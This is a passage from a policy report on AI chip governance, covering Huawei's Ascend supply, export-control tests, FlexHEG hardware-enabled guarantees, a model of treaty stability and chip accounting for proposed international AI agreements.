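The first two rows are closest to Huawei's position today. Even if 40 percent of customers want to leave, coverage barely changes when the independent producer has few chips to spare. In the third row, chips are plentiful, so the share of customers willing to leave limits how far coverage falls. Coverage falls sharply only when both that share and the supply of spare chips are large.

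A low rate of switching this year is weak evidence that customers accept tracking, because some may be waiting for chips from the independent producer. Their orders could also help that producer raise money for new factories. A coalition that looked only at current sales might miss the problem until those factories opened.

Buyers can also go without chips, either by choice or because their government decides for them, as Beijing did with the H200s in Hong Kong. Huawei could not quickly replace another 600,000 H100e, so Chinese developers had less computing power than American rules would have allowed. While that shortfall lasts, China's import restrictions limit its AI companies much as an American export ban would.

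### Buyers outside China

China is an unusual test of whether tracking itself drives customers away, because its government wants to build a domestic chip industry anyway. Countries without a large chip maker would provide better evidence, but there is little so far because Huawei has shelved its plans to sell Ascend chips around the world.

In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks about a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. The project's backers presented it as a way to build national AI infrastructure, not as a response to tracking.

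The United Arab Emirates (UAE) made the opposite choice, evidently because it considered access to Nvidia's best hardware worth considerable outside scrutiny. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, while seeking advanced American chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to two companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

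Fudan's researchers argue that, under such bargains, location checks combined with American inspections and demands for customer information could turn a foreign data centre into something like an American "enclave". Governments in Europe and Southeast Asia might share that concern. But the argument comes from a Chinese university, and the UAE's decision is better evidence of what a buyer will accept when the alternative is much weaker hardware.

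### The foreign availability test

The US Export Administration Regulations recognise "foreign availability" when a source outside the United States can supply a comparable product in large enough quantities to make an American export control ineffective. In 1989, the Commerce Department used this reasoning to lift controls on selling ordinary desktop computers to the Soviet bloc, because buyers there could already get similar machines from other countries.

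The test has four parts, and Ascends do not yet pass all of them.

| Part of the test | Buyers in China | Buyers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Non-American source | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable quality | More arithmetic per second than the H20, but less than the H200 | Far behind Nvidia's newest chips |
| Available in practice | Yes, though buyers may have to wait | Hardly, because Huawei has shelved its export plans |
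| Sufficient quantity | No, because orders exceed output | No |

The test's result depends partly on which American chip is used for comparison. Foreign products look more comparable when export controls allow only weak American chips. Huawei had a plausible substitute for the H20 in 2025, but in November 2026 Reuters still described the H200 as having capabilities that Chinese chips had yet to match.

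A finding of foreign availability would not automatically cancel a location requirement. The test is whether an export control still works, whereas a location check is a condition on chips that companies can still sell. The president can also keep a control in place for national security reasons. But similar reasoning appeared in the August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, which had a waiver clause that took account of the volume of foreign chips.

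A requirement that the United States imposes alone is therefore easiest to defend while Huawei has few chips to export. Congress recognised in American export law that unilateral controls tend to be less effective when buyers can easily get the same goods elsewhere. If other countries that design accelerators adopted the same requirement, customers would have fewer ways to avoid it, but they could still buy from Huawei once it had enough chips to export.

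## FlexHEG: could rival producers install a mechanism that both sides trust?

Location checks and usage licences put one side in control, so Huawei and Washington would each reject a mechanism that the other controlled. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed alternative. Rival states would design it and oversee its production together, so that each could rely on it without trusting the other.

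David Dalrymple, who came up with the idea of FlexHEGs, says one must be trustworthy to the chip's owner as well as to outsiders, unlike the Intel Management Engine, a closed control processor inside many Intel chips. The fullest account of how rival states might come to trust a FlexHEG is Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the last of three reports that ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned.

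### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's two main parts. The first is a small extra processor, called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through it, so it can check the chip's work against a rule. The second is a sealed enclosure around both processors and the chip's memory. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys. In stricter versions, the circuit also blows microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip.

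A limit on the size of training runs might work as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its own chip performs for a given model.
2. The processors across the cluster exchange encrypted, signed messages and add up their counts.
3. They compare the total with the agreed limit.
4. They sign a statement that the run stayed below the limit. The statement does not reveal the total or anything else about the model.

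The same hardware could also enforce the limit by stopping a run that reached it, but this needs a stronger enclosure. An enclosure used only to verify what a chip has done has to show an inspector that someone tampered with it, whereas one used to restrict what the chip will do in future has to disable the chip before an attacker gets around the rule.

No one appears to have built a complete FlexHEG. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but the prototype they mention relied on measurements of power use. Ansari warns that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The enclosure may be an even harder problem. In 2025, only four devices on sale had the top American rating for physical protection of cryptographic hardware. Petrie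 and Aarne think similar protection could work for AI chips if engineers can adapt it to their shape and heat, but they are unsure whether even the existing devices would withstand an attack by a state.

### Three routes to a trusted design

The quickest route is to let the other side's experts examine a security design already on the market. Its maker would share the source code and design documents and explain each design choice. Reviewers would then take apart some finished chips to check that they match the documents.

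This is cheap, but Aarne and Petrie doubt it would be enough for long. Commercial designers work in a hurry and usually plan for weaker attackers than a rival state. They may also tie the security features so closely to their own processors that another maker cannot copy them. Reviewers might also miss a deliberate flaw. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, whose designs were open to inspection. Public designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would make a better starting point than a company's private design.

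An independent producer would have to reveal secrets to have its FlexHEG reviewed. In May 2026 Huawei announced that CANN, the software layer between AI programs and its Ascend chips, was fully open source, as Zhang reported in *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (2026). But reviewers would also need to see firmware and circuits, where a hidden flaw would do more damage.

The second route is for the rivals to design the parts together from scratch. Each side would have to justify every choice to the other, which would make it harder to add a weakness unnoticed. Aarne and Petrie think this is most useful for the enclosure, because engineers can check software and circuit logic mathematically but have no comparable way to check a physical barrier.

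The main drawback is how long it would take. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading accelerator designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that those chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. If chipmakers started in December 2026, the change would be complete between 2030 and 2034. The estimate uses Nvidia's rate of growth. Huawei's older Ascend chips would probably stay useful for longer, because its output is growing more slowly. These figures also exclude the time that rival governments would need to agree to start.

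### Two processors that must agree

The third route needs the least cooperation. Each bloc designs and builds its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device contains both processors. The device works only while their outputs match. Suppose the American processor has a hidden flaw that lets American companies exceed the training limit. When it approves an oversized run, the Chinese processor rejects the run and the device locks. Countries outside both blocs could rely on the device too, as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

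Aarne and Petrie suggest that pairing might raise the overhead from 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost. On the $12 billion of AI chips that Huawei expected to sell in 2026, the overhead would rise from $600 million to $1.2 billion. The two processors also need an enclosure that both sides trust, since an attacker who could reach the circuit that compares their outputs could fake a match. One solution is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

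A more serious weakness of pairing is that one processor could be rigged to disagree with the other. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised processor could sabotage the chip, so a design that stops each bloc from cheating might also let each bloc shut down the other's data centres. They mention using three processors that vote. One saboteur could not then stop the chip, but two working together could outvote the remaining processor, and the blocs would have to agree on who makes the third one.

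Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, because each would want a seal that its rival could not break. They reject the same arrangement for guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other side's chips.

An independent producer might not have to redesign its accelerator for any of these routes. Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which carries data between chips in different servers. Other companies can make that card, and nobody has to trust the accelerator's inner workings. Huawei could keep the Ascend's circuits secret and accept a jointly made card beside it. But a separate card is easier to remove than a circuit on the chip, so this version depends more on the enclosure and on inspections.

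The mechanism could also go in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers are working on HBM that can do some computing, and guarantee logic there could access a model directly. The coalition's memory companies could then put a mechanism into all of Huawei's Ascend chips that use their HBM. That opportunity is shrinking as Huawei turns to Chinese memory and to chips that need no HBM. A Chinese buyer would also have good reason to fear a foreign processor that can access its models.

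### Production oversight and what a sample can catch

A sound design is no help if someone changes it in the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose a series of checks on the production of guarantee processors:

- Factory machines would make only the approved design unless an international representative authorised a change.
- Staff from each bloc would watch the site, along with security cameras.
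- A party other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chance would decide which laboratory received which batch.
- Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch.
- Inspectors would test about 1 in 1,000 finished devices much more thoroughly, including by imaging their circuits.

The last check has simple arithmetic. If inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices, and n devices are compromised, then:

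chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 compromised devices and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of sampling at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. (Aarne and Petrie's footnote mistakenly describes this formula as the chance of sampling none.) The chance rises with the number of devices the attacker needs to compromise.

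| Compromised devices | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

Sampling therefore offers strong protection against a secret training run, which would need tens of thousands of chips, but almost none against the theft of a finished model, because one compromised device might be enough to copy it out of the system.

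These figures also hold only if inspectors recognise a compromised device when they test it. If they noticed the flaw only half the time, the effective sampling rate would halve and the 63 percent would fall to 39 percent. Aarne and Petrie suggest saving money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors imaged one in ten, and only imaging could reveal the flaw, they would have a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

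Oversight on this scale would require Huawei to let foreign staff watch part of its supply chain. The jointly made network card would also help here, because the observers could work at a separate factory and would not need to see how SMIC makes Ascend dies. But inspectors can only sample devices that pass through the supervised line, so even perfect tests of every guarantee processor would reveal nothing about Ascends that Huawei had sold without one.

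### The condition for keeping an agreement

Even a perfect FlexHEG does not make a state sign an agreement or stay in it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to study when a state would do so. In the model, two states or blocs have an agreement on AI development, and each can keep to it or secretly break it. Once one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to develop AI.

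The payoffs are as follows:

- If both keep the agreement, each gets 1.
- If they race and one wins without a catastrophe, the winner gets more than 1 and the loser gets 0.
- If the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control of AI, both get 0.

Keeping the agreement is the better choice when:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the first to defect wins < 1

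In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74 percent. The result changes a good deal with the inputs.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Agreement holds if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
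| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

The last row is the most worrying because an even race gives each side a 50 percent chance, so if winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, a state would defect even if its rival would notice at once. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 times as a compromise, but they accept that a state which valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put winning at 2 to 10 times. Their 10 percent risk of catastrophe is somewhat better supported. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise the figure because the survey did not assume an uncontrolled race.

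If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the agreement holds however good the defector's chances are. At a value of 1.5, the risk must be above a third. (The appendix gives a different general formula for this threshold, but it does not follow from the model's own condition.)

The model also values losing to a rival at 0, the same as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3, the 74 percent threshold in the main example would drop to 68 percent.

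### How uncovered chips change the condition

The model accounts for detection only through the defector's chance of winning, which stays near 50 percent if the other side notices quickly and rises if the defector has time to build a lead. Uncovered chips make quick detection less likely, because no guarantee processor records what they do. They also give the defector more computing power to use before anyone responds.

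The table below uses invented probabilities to separate these two effects. Quick detection leaves the defector with a 50 percent chance of winning. As in the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent.

| Uncovered supply | Chance of quick detection | Chance of winning if detection is late | Overall chance of winning | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 60% | 51% | 0.69 |
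| Medium | 60% | 80% | 62% | 0.84 |
| Large | 30% | 95% | 82% | 1.10 |

Keeping the agreement is worth 1, so it holds in the first two rows and fails in the third. The first two results may be optimistic, because the model assumes that an agreement removes the major risks for as long as both sides keep it. If someone else could still cause a catastrophe with uncovered chips, the agreement would be worth less to both sides. A remaining risk of 5 percent would lower its value from 1 to 0.95 and the threshold from 74 to 70 percent.

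Huawei's current output looks too small to put China in the third row. Its 2026 production has only 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, so China would have a poor chance of winning an open race with Ascends alone. The United States may be more tempted to race. In the main example, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would get 1.08 from racing, slightly more than from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions to keep the leader in the agreement. In this example, those concessions would need to be worth about 8 percent of the agreement's value.

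But a strict limit on training would make a small supply of uncovered chips much more valuable. If both sides agreed to a limit of 10^26 operations per run, no run in a covered data centre could exceed it, however large the data centre was. An uncovered cluster of Ascends equal to 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in about a month at 40 percent utilisation, and would then be training the largest new model anywhere. Nvidia's much greater output would not help the United States until it discovered the violation and left the agreement too.

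How quickly a state can respond when its rival breaks an agreement depends on whether FlexHEGs only verify compliance or enforce the rules. With verification alone, both sides can abandon the rules on the same day, but with enforcement, a state that secretly learned to unlock its own chips could gain a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect agreements based on verification to be more stable in most cases.

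An independent producer could also escape an enforced agreement more slowly, by going back to making chips without FlexHEGs. Huawei's eight-month production time would give other states a chance to react if they noticed.

### What a producer could gain

The best political argument for installing a FlexHEG is that a rival would have to install one too. O'Gara and colleagues expect such mutual assurance to make states more willing to cooperate. The argument appeals only to a government that fears an AI race more than it hopes to win one. It gives Beijing a reason to act, but Huawei on its own would gain little from the assurance.

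Commercial rewards are easier to find for American companies than for Huawei. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, expect built-in verification to simplify compliance, protect intellectual property and open markets that security fears now close. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers adoption a bigger obstacle than technical feasibility, and argues that chip makers would prefer one international standard to many national ones. But the companies Gomes discusses are Nvidia, TSMC, Intel and AMD. Huawei has no spare chips to export, so for now access to foreign markets is worth little to it, and it would value foreign memory more.

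Petrie and colleagues imagine a gradual path in which customers first demand better protection for their models and data, American export rules then require some of the same features, and governments later adapt those features for a treaty. Only the first step applies to Huawei, but the evidence for that step is encouraging.

### Security features on Ascend chips

Confidential computing keeps a customer's data and models hidden from the company that runs the data centre. It normally includes attestation, and a FlexHEG needs both confidentiality and attestation.

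Huawei has worked on confidential computing and attestation for several years. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich added both to an older Ascend, the 910A, by changing its firmware. This slowed the running of trained models by less than 1 percent. The result is good evidence that Huawei could add attestation to some existing Ascends without new circuits. But Huawei would still sign the firmware and provide the chip's original key, so a foreign inspector would have to trust Huawei on both.

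The idea has since appeared in products. In a white paper on computing security, Huawei (2025) describes a protected area on Ascend chips that shields model weights and user data during both training and use, and lists remote attestation among its security features. Kunpeng's *Feature Updates*, the release notes for software on Huawei's Kunpeng server processors, lists new support for running a model on a single Ascend card inside a protected container. Kunpeng's *What's New* lists functions added in December 2025 that are based on the SM algorithms, China's national encryption standards.

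Huawei's white paper lists confidential computing for whole clusters, rather than single cards, as future work. Nvidia's version already encrypts the links between GPUs and lets a customer verify the whole system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Huawei would need something similar before an Ascend cluster could be used to prove how large a training run had been.

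Chinese researchers are interested in the underlying technology too. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reviews 51 designs for protected computing on accelerators. The team included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the financial technology company Ant Group. *Confidential Computing Techniques in Neural Network Training and Inference* (2026), a survey in the Chinese Journal of Computers, calls for standard interfaces, verifiable execution and programmable security, all of which a FlexHEG would need. Both papers are about protecting data and models, and neither proposes letting foreign governments check Chinese chips.

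Customer demand will probably not make the technology secure enough for a FlexHEG. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields overlap, finds that commercial products have moved towards protection that barely slows the machine, even if it is less resistant to physical attack. That suits a bank renting Ascends from a cloud company it mostly trusts, but a FlexHEG has to withstand attacks by the data centre's owner.

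Beijing might want such control for its own purposes, and could use much of the same hardware to locate its scarce Ascend chips or prevent training it had not approved. Huawei's white paper cites China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan, which supports exploring ways to make AI services traceable. That wording concerns services rather than chips, and China might hold every key in a domestic system. But Huawei would gain experience building mechanisms that constrain a chip's owner, and a later agreement could add a second key.

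### Why a producer might refuse

The H20 dispute showed that both sides fear backdoors, and the fear is not limited to rivals. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry about American control through its software. If allies have such doubts about an aircraft, China is unlikely to accept a foreign-designed processor in its largest data centres without a very thorough review.

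FlexHEG's designers have tried to rule out remote shutdown. The circuit that destroys a chip after tampering is separate from the guarantee processor, so that no one can trigger it over a network. But in one version, a chip stops working unless it gets new firmware about every three months, and all the approving states must sign that firmware. A single state could then halt everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

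Aarne and Petrie would address this by letting a majority extend the life of the old firmware. With three approving blocs, two could still refuse together and put pressure on the third, and China might well expect to be the third. Another safeguard would allow small-scale computing whatever the approvers did, but Aarne and Petrie expect this to be too difficult for early versions.

A FlexHEG that only verified would avoid most of this problem, because it could not stop the chip. The owner would also know what each statement revealed and could decline to provide it. A suspicious producer would find this version the easiest to accept.

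The direct cost is probably a smaller obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that makers would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in normal conditions, 5 percent to satisfy regulations and 20 percent with strong political backing. Huawei's customers already wait for chips and pay rising prices, so they would probably accept a 5 percent increase. Huawei may care more about the engineers it would have to move off work on its next Ascend chip, and about what foreign reviewers would learn.

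A producer that refuses to install the mechanism can also use its refusal to win customers. According to CSIS, companies in Europe and Asia did this in the 1990s by marketing alternatives to the Clipper chip on privacy and sovereignty grounds.

No independent producer is known to have committed to a FlexHEG, or to any other on-chip mechanism that a foreign government could verify. Huawei's security features show that it could build some of the parts, but its published reasons for building them are commercial. Gomes argues that uncovered chips will shrink as a share of the total if every new accelerator has attestation, but that share may not shrink if a large producer keeps making accelerators without it.

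A producer could make a much smaller commitment first. Aarne and Petrie point out that if FlexHEG devices were scarce, states could reserve them for testing finished models. American and Chinese developers could run agreed safety tests on a few jointly built machines and publish signed results, without showing each other the models. Huawei would not have to change its Ascend chips. The tests would provide good evidence about the models that developers chose to submit, but a state could still train another model in secret and never submit it.

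## Chip accounting in proposed AI agreements when one producer is not counted

A state that wants to train an AI model in secret needs chips that nobody is monitoring. Most proposals for an international agreement on AI therefore rely on chip accounting, which compares the number of chips made with the number declared.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the scheme that later proposals build on. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips. Inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so Shavit also proposed a directory of who owns the world's data-centre AI chips.

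Later proposals kept the directory but relied less on the fingerprints. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a version that needs no on-chip mechanism. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out the directory in treaty articles. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can show it is safe. The draft agreement therefore sets strict limits, including a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a level that 50 to 100 models had already passed by mid-2025.

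### From foundry record to scrap

In these proposals, a chip passes through five stages, each of which leaves a record.

1. **Foundry.** Inspectors or cameras count the wafers at each plant. Shavit put the number of plants that could make efficient AI chips at fewer than two dozen in 2023.
2. **Packaging.** The wafers go to other companies, which cut them into dies and join the dies to memory. If any go missing on the way, the last holder is responsible.
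3. **Installation.** The finished chip's identity number enters the directory under its owner's name. The draft agreement requires states to register every cluster above 16 H100e, to update the register at least every 90 days, and to give two weeks' notice before moving a chip.
4. **Inspection.** Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, confirm that the owner still has them, and look for signs of tampering.
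5. **Scrapping.** Under the draft agreement, a broken chip counts as a working one until the owner destroys it under supervision and files a certificate.

The scrapping rule matters because a company can easily hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. If a packaging company handles 1 million chips and reports that 20 percent failed when only 19 percent did, it has recorded 10,000 working chips as waste.

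Shavit also calculated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year, out of a world total of 10 million, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. By the same formula, a limit of 10^24 would require about 2,300. However many inspectors there were, they would never select a chip that was missing from the directory.

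### The balance, with and without a production record

The basic sum is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

Suppose the coalition's makers produce 1 million chips, states declare 985,000, and destruction certificates cover 12,000. The other 3,000 are missing. Because every chip has a serial number, inspectors know which 3,000 they are and who last had them.

If an independent producer keeps inspectors out, the first term, "chips made", becomes an estimate that can't be checked against serial numbers. The producer can then hide as many chips as the estimate might have missed.

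Forecasts of Chinese memory production show how large that error can be. Early in 2026, one forecast was that Chinese companies would make 2 million stacks of HBM, and another was 7 million. Seven million stacks would be enough for about 590,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. At the same rate, 2 million would be enough for about 170,000. If Huawei declared 170,000 chips, whether the accounts balanced would depend on which forecast the inspectors believed.

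| Chinese HBM output | 910Cs made (estimate) | 910Cs declared | Missing chips | Missing computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million stacks | 170,000 | 170,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 million stacks | 590,000 | 170,000 | 420,000 | About 340,000 H100e |

In September, Epoch AI's later estimate was that Huawei would make 240,000 of its newer 950DT chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, or about 120,000 H100e. That is close to the low forecast in the table, 170,000 910Cs, which comes to about 140,000 H100e. Better evidence appears to narrow the range. But Huawei can also read the published estimates, and a producer that wanted to cheat would declare a number consistent with them.

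Even an exact count of memory stacks would leave the number of chips very uncertain. A 910C uses eight stacks, so 590,000 chips contain about 4.7 million. The conversion therefore implies that about a third of the 7 million stacks are wasted or used elsewhere. If every stack went into a working 910C, the same supply would make 875,000 chips. Inspectors who monitored only the memory plants would have to rely on Huawei's account of what happened to the remaining stacks.

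Counting HBM also misses chips that use none, such as the 950PR, which makes up about half of Huawei's expected output in 2026. The notes to the draft agreement suggest recognising AI chips by their large amounts of HBM and their specialised arithmetic circuits. A 950PR would have only the circuits, so inspectors would need to track more than the memory supply to find it.

The balance of missing chips is negative when a producer declares more chips than inspectors estimate it made. If inspectors estimate 170,000 and the producer declares 240,000, the balance is minus 70,000. This proves that the estimate was too low, but the producer may still have made more than 240,000.

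Mistakes also add up from year to year, because chips hidden in one year can still be used in later years. If an estimate is 50,000 H100e too low each year, up to 150,000 H100e could be hidden after three years, minus any that have worn out.

### How small the error has to be

The size of the error matters only in relation to what the hidden chips could do. Suppose a state hides 5,000 H100e and runs them at 40 percent utilisation. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, so the time to reach the draft agreement's ban is:

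10^24 ÷ (5,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 506,000 seconds, or about six days

Those 5,000 H100e are 0.6 percent of the 880,000 H100e that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Outside estimates of chip production are far less accurate than that, and those for 2025 differed by up to a factor of four.

The draft also sets two lower limits. States must report and get approval for any run above 10^22 operations. The draft forbids further training above 10^23 operations for models that existed when the agreement began. The table compares a hidden cluster of 5,000 H100e with the largest cluster anyone may keep undeclared.

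| Limit in the draft agreement | Time for 16 H100e | Time for 5,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations: needs approval | 18 days | 84 minutes |
| 10^23 operations: ban on further training of existing models | 6 months | 14 hours |
| 10^24 operations: ban on any training run | 5 years | 6 days |

The cluster limit works well for the main ban, since few people would wait five years for one training run. It works less well for the ban on further training, because someone with an undeclared cluster of legal size could break that ban in six months. The draft's own times are shorter because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation. On those assumptions, 16 H100e would reach 10^24 operations in two years and 10^23 in about ten weeks.

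A state could also divide 5,000 H100e among 313 sites, each small enough to escape registration. The draft forbids this if the sites work together on one job, but inspectors would have to discover that they did. The draft also caps the memory of an undeclared cluster at 1,280 gigabytes, to make joint training harder. For 910Cs, with 128 gigabytes each, the memory cap is stricter than the registration threshold and allows only ten chips.

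Other proposals would tolerate a larger error. *How to Catch a GPU* lists one that bans training above 10^25 operations and two that set the limit at 10^27. The next table shows how much hidden computing power would reach each limit in 100 days, again at 40 percent utilisation.

| Limit on a training run | Hidden computing power needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 H100e | 0.03% |
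| 10^25 operations | 2,900 H100e | 0.3% |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 H100e | 33% |

With a limit of 10^27, inspectors could misjudge Huawei's output by almost a third and still rule out a forbidden run within 100 days. The two memory forecasts differ by more than that margin, at 340,000 H100e. If Ascends reached only 20 percent utilisation, which is possible given Huawei's software problems, a cheat would need twice as many chips. That would make verification easier, but not enough to make the stricter limits verifiable.

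All of these limits would have to fall over time, because training methods keep improving. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. An agreement meant to prevent a given ability would have to lower its limit at the same pace.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. Training it in 100 days would need about 29,000 H100e, so a state with 5,000 hidden H100e could not do it. If the number of operations required falls threefold a year, the same model needs 9,800 H100e after one year and 3,300 after two. By then the hidden chips are enough, even though the state has hidden no more of them and the inspectors' estimate is as good as it was. If the requirement fell sixtyfold a year, 490 H100e would be enough after one year.

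The draft agreement would restrict research into more efficient training to slow this decline. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, thinks these restrictions would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Chips already in use

A perfect record of new production would still leave out every chip sold before the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Many of these could probably be traced with more work, but according to the paper, roughly a million would likely remain unexplained.

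A chip's owner is also much easier to identify than its location. Epoch AI had traced only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, although it was looking for large sites and did not try to find them all.

Smuggled chips are among the hardest to find because the official sales record ends with a front company. The draft agreement estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. Inspectors could at least start with Nvidia's sales records for its legal sales, but they would need Huawei's records for Ascend chips. The draft lists Huawei among the companies that should hand over several years of sales records.

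Mechanisms can be added to some old chips, but this cannot solve the problem of uncounted chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the secret key in an H100 would withstand an attack by a capable state. They estimate that engineers could develop a secure add-on processor and a tamper-proof enclosure in one to two years, and that making and fitting them would take about another year. Fitting the enclosure requires physical access to the chip, so a retrofit works only on chips that inspectors have already found. A firmware update can be installed without a visit, but owners can decline it.

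Shavit accepted that inspectors cannot guarantee detecting a training run small enough for older, unlisted chips to perform together. That size limit should fall as the chips age. But a chip that is too slow or uses too much power for a business may still suit a government, which can afford to waste electricity on a secret project.

The draft agreement would gather existing chips into buildings that inspectors can watch. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely for permitted work. The agreement's appendix sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters.

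| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e |

The treaty text gives states only 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100e. The appendix allows more time, which is probably more realistic. Most chips are in a few large data centres, so inspectors could quickly account for most of the world's computing power, but enough chips would remain unaccounted for to be a concern.

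Barnett considers existing chips considerably harder to track than new ones, and points out that the prospect of an agreement could make tracking harder still, because a government that expects restrictions has a reason to build up a private stock first. It may also have chips in military data centres that it will not open to foreigners, and its rivals would suspect it of having more there than it did.

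### Finding chips that nobody declared

A coalition that cannot count a producer's chips can monitor what goes into making them. Shavit suggested tracking sales of lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, so that no state could open a new plant unnoticed. The number of machines also limits how many chips a producer can make, but for Huawei, memory sets a much lower limit.

*How to Catch a GPU* presents tracking new production as more likely to succeed than finding hidden chips. It says a coalition should be able to halt production if tracking failed, because so few companies can make the essential parts. This argument works for TSMC and the three big memory makers, but it is much less convincing for SMIC and CXMT, which would stop production only if Beijing agreed. The paper explicitly considers only what is technically possible and leaves aside sovereignty, which is most of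 the problem when a producer is independent.

If inspectors cannot determine how many chips were produced, they can look for the chips themselves. They can detect a large cluster by its power and cooling, as the satellite images of Horinger showed. The table combines the descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* with the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 operations at 40 percent utilisation. The power figures are for H100s, and Ascends would use more.

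| Hidden cluster | Power | What an observer might see | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or chillers too big for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

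The third row's cluster of 1,000 H100e looks like any medium-sized commercial building, yet it could be used to break the draft agreement's main ban in a month. In one test that the paper cites, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed every site below that size.

Electricity records have the same weakness. Unlike most offices and shops, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Between 335 and 1,325 ordinary data centres also use more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could hide a cluster of that size fairly easily, and could then link 20 of them to train one large model. A government set on cheating would probably do this even if it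 cost 30 percent more than using a single site.

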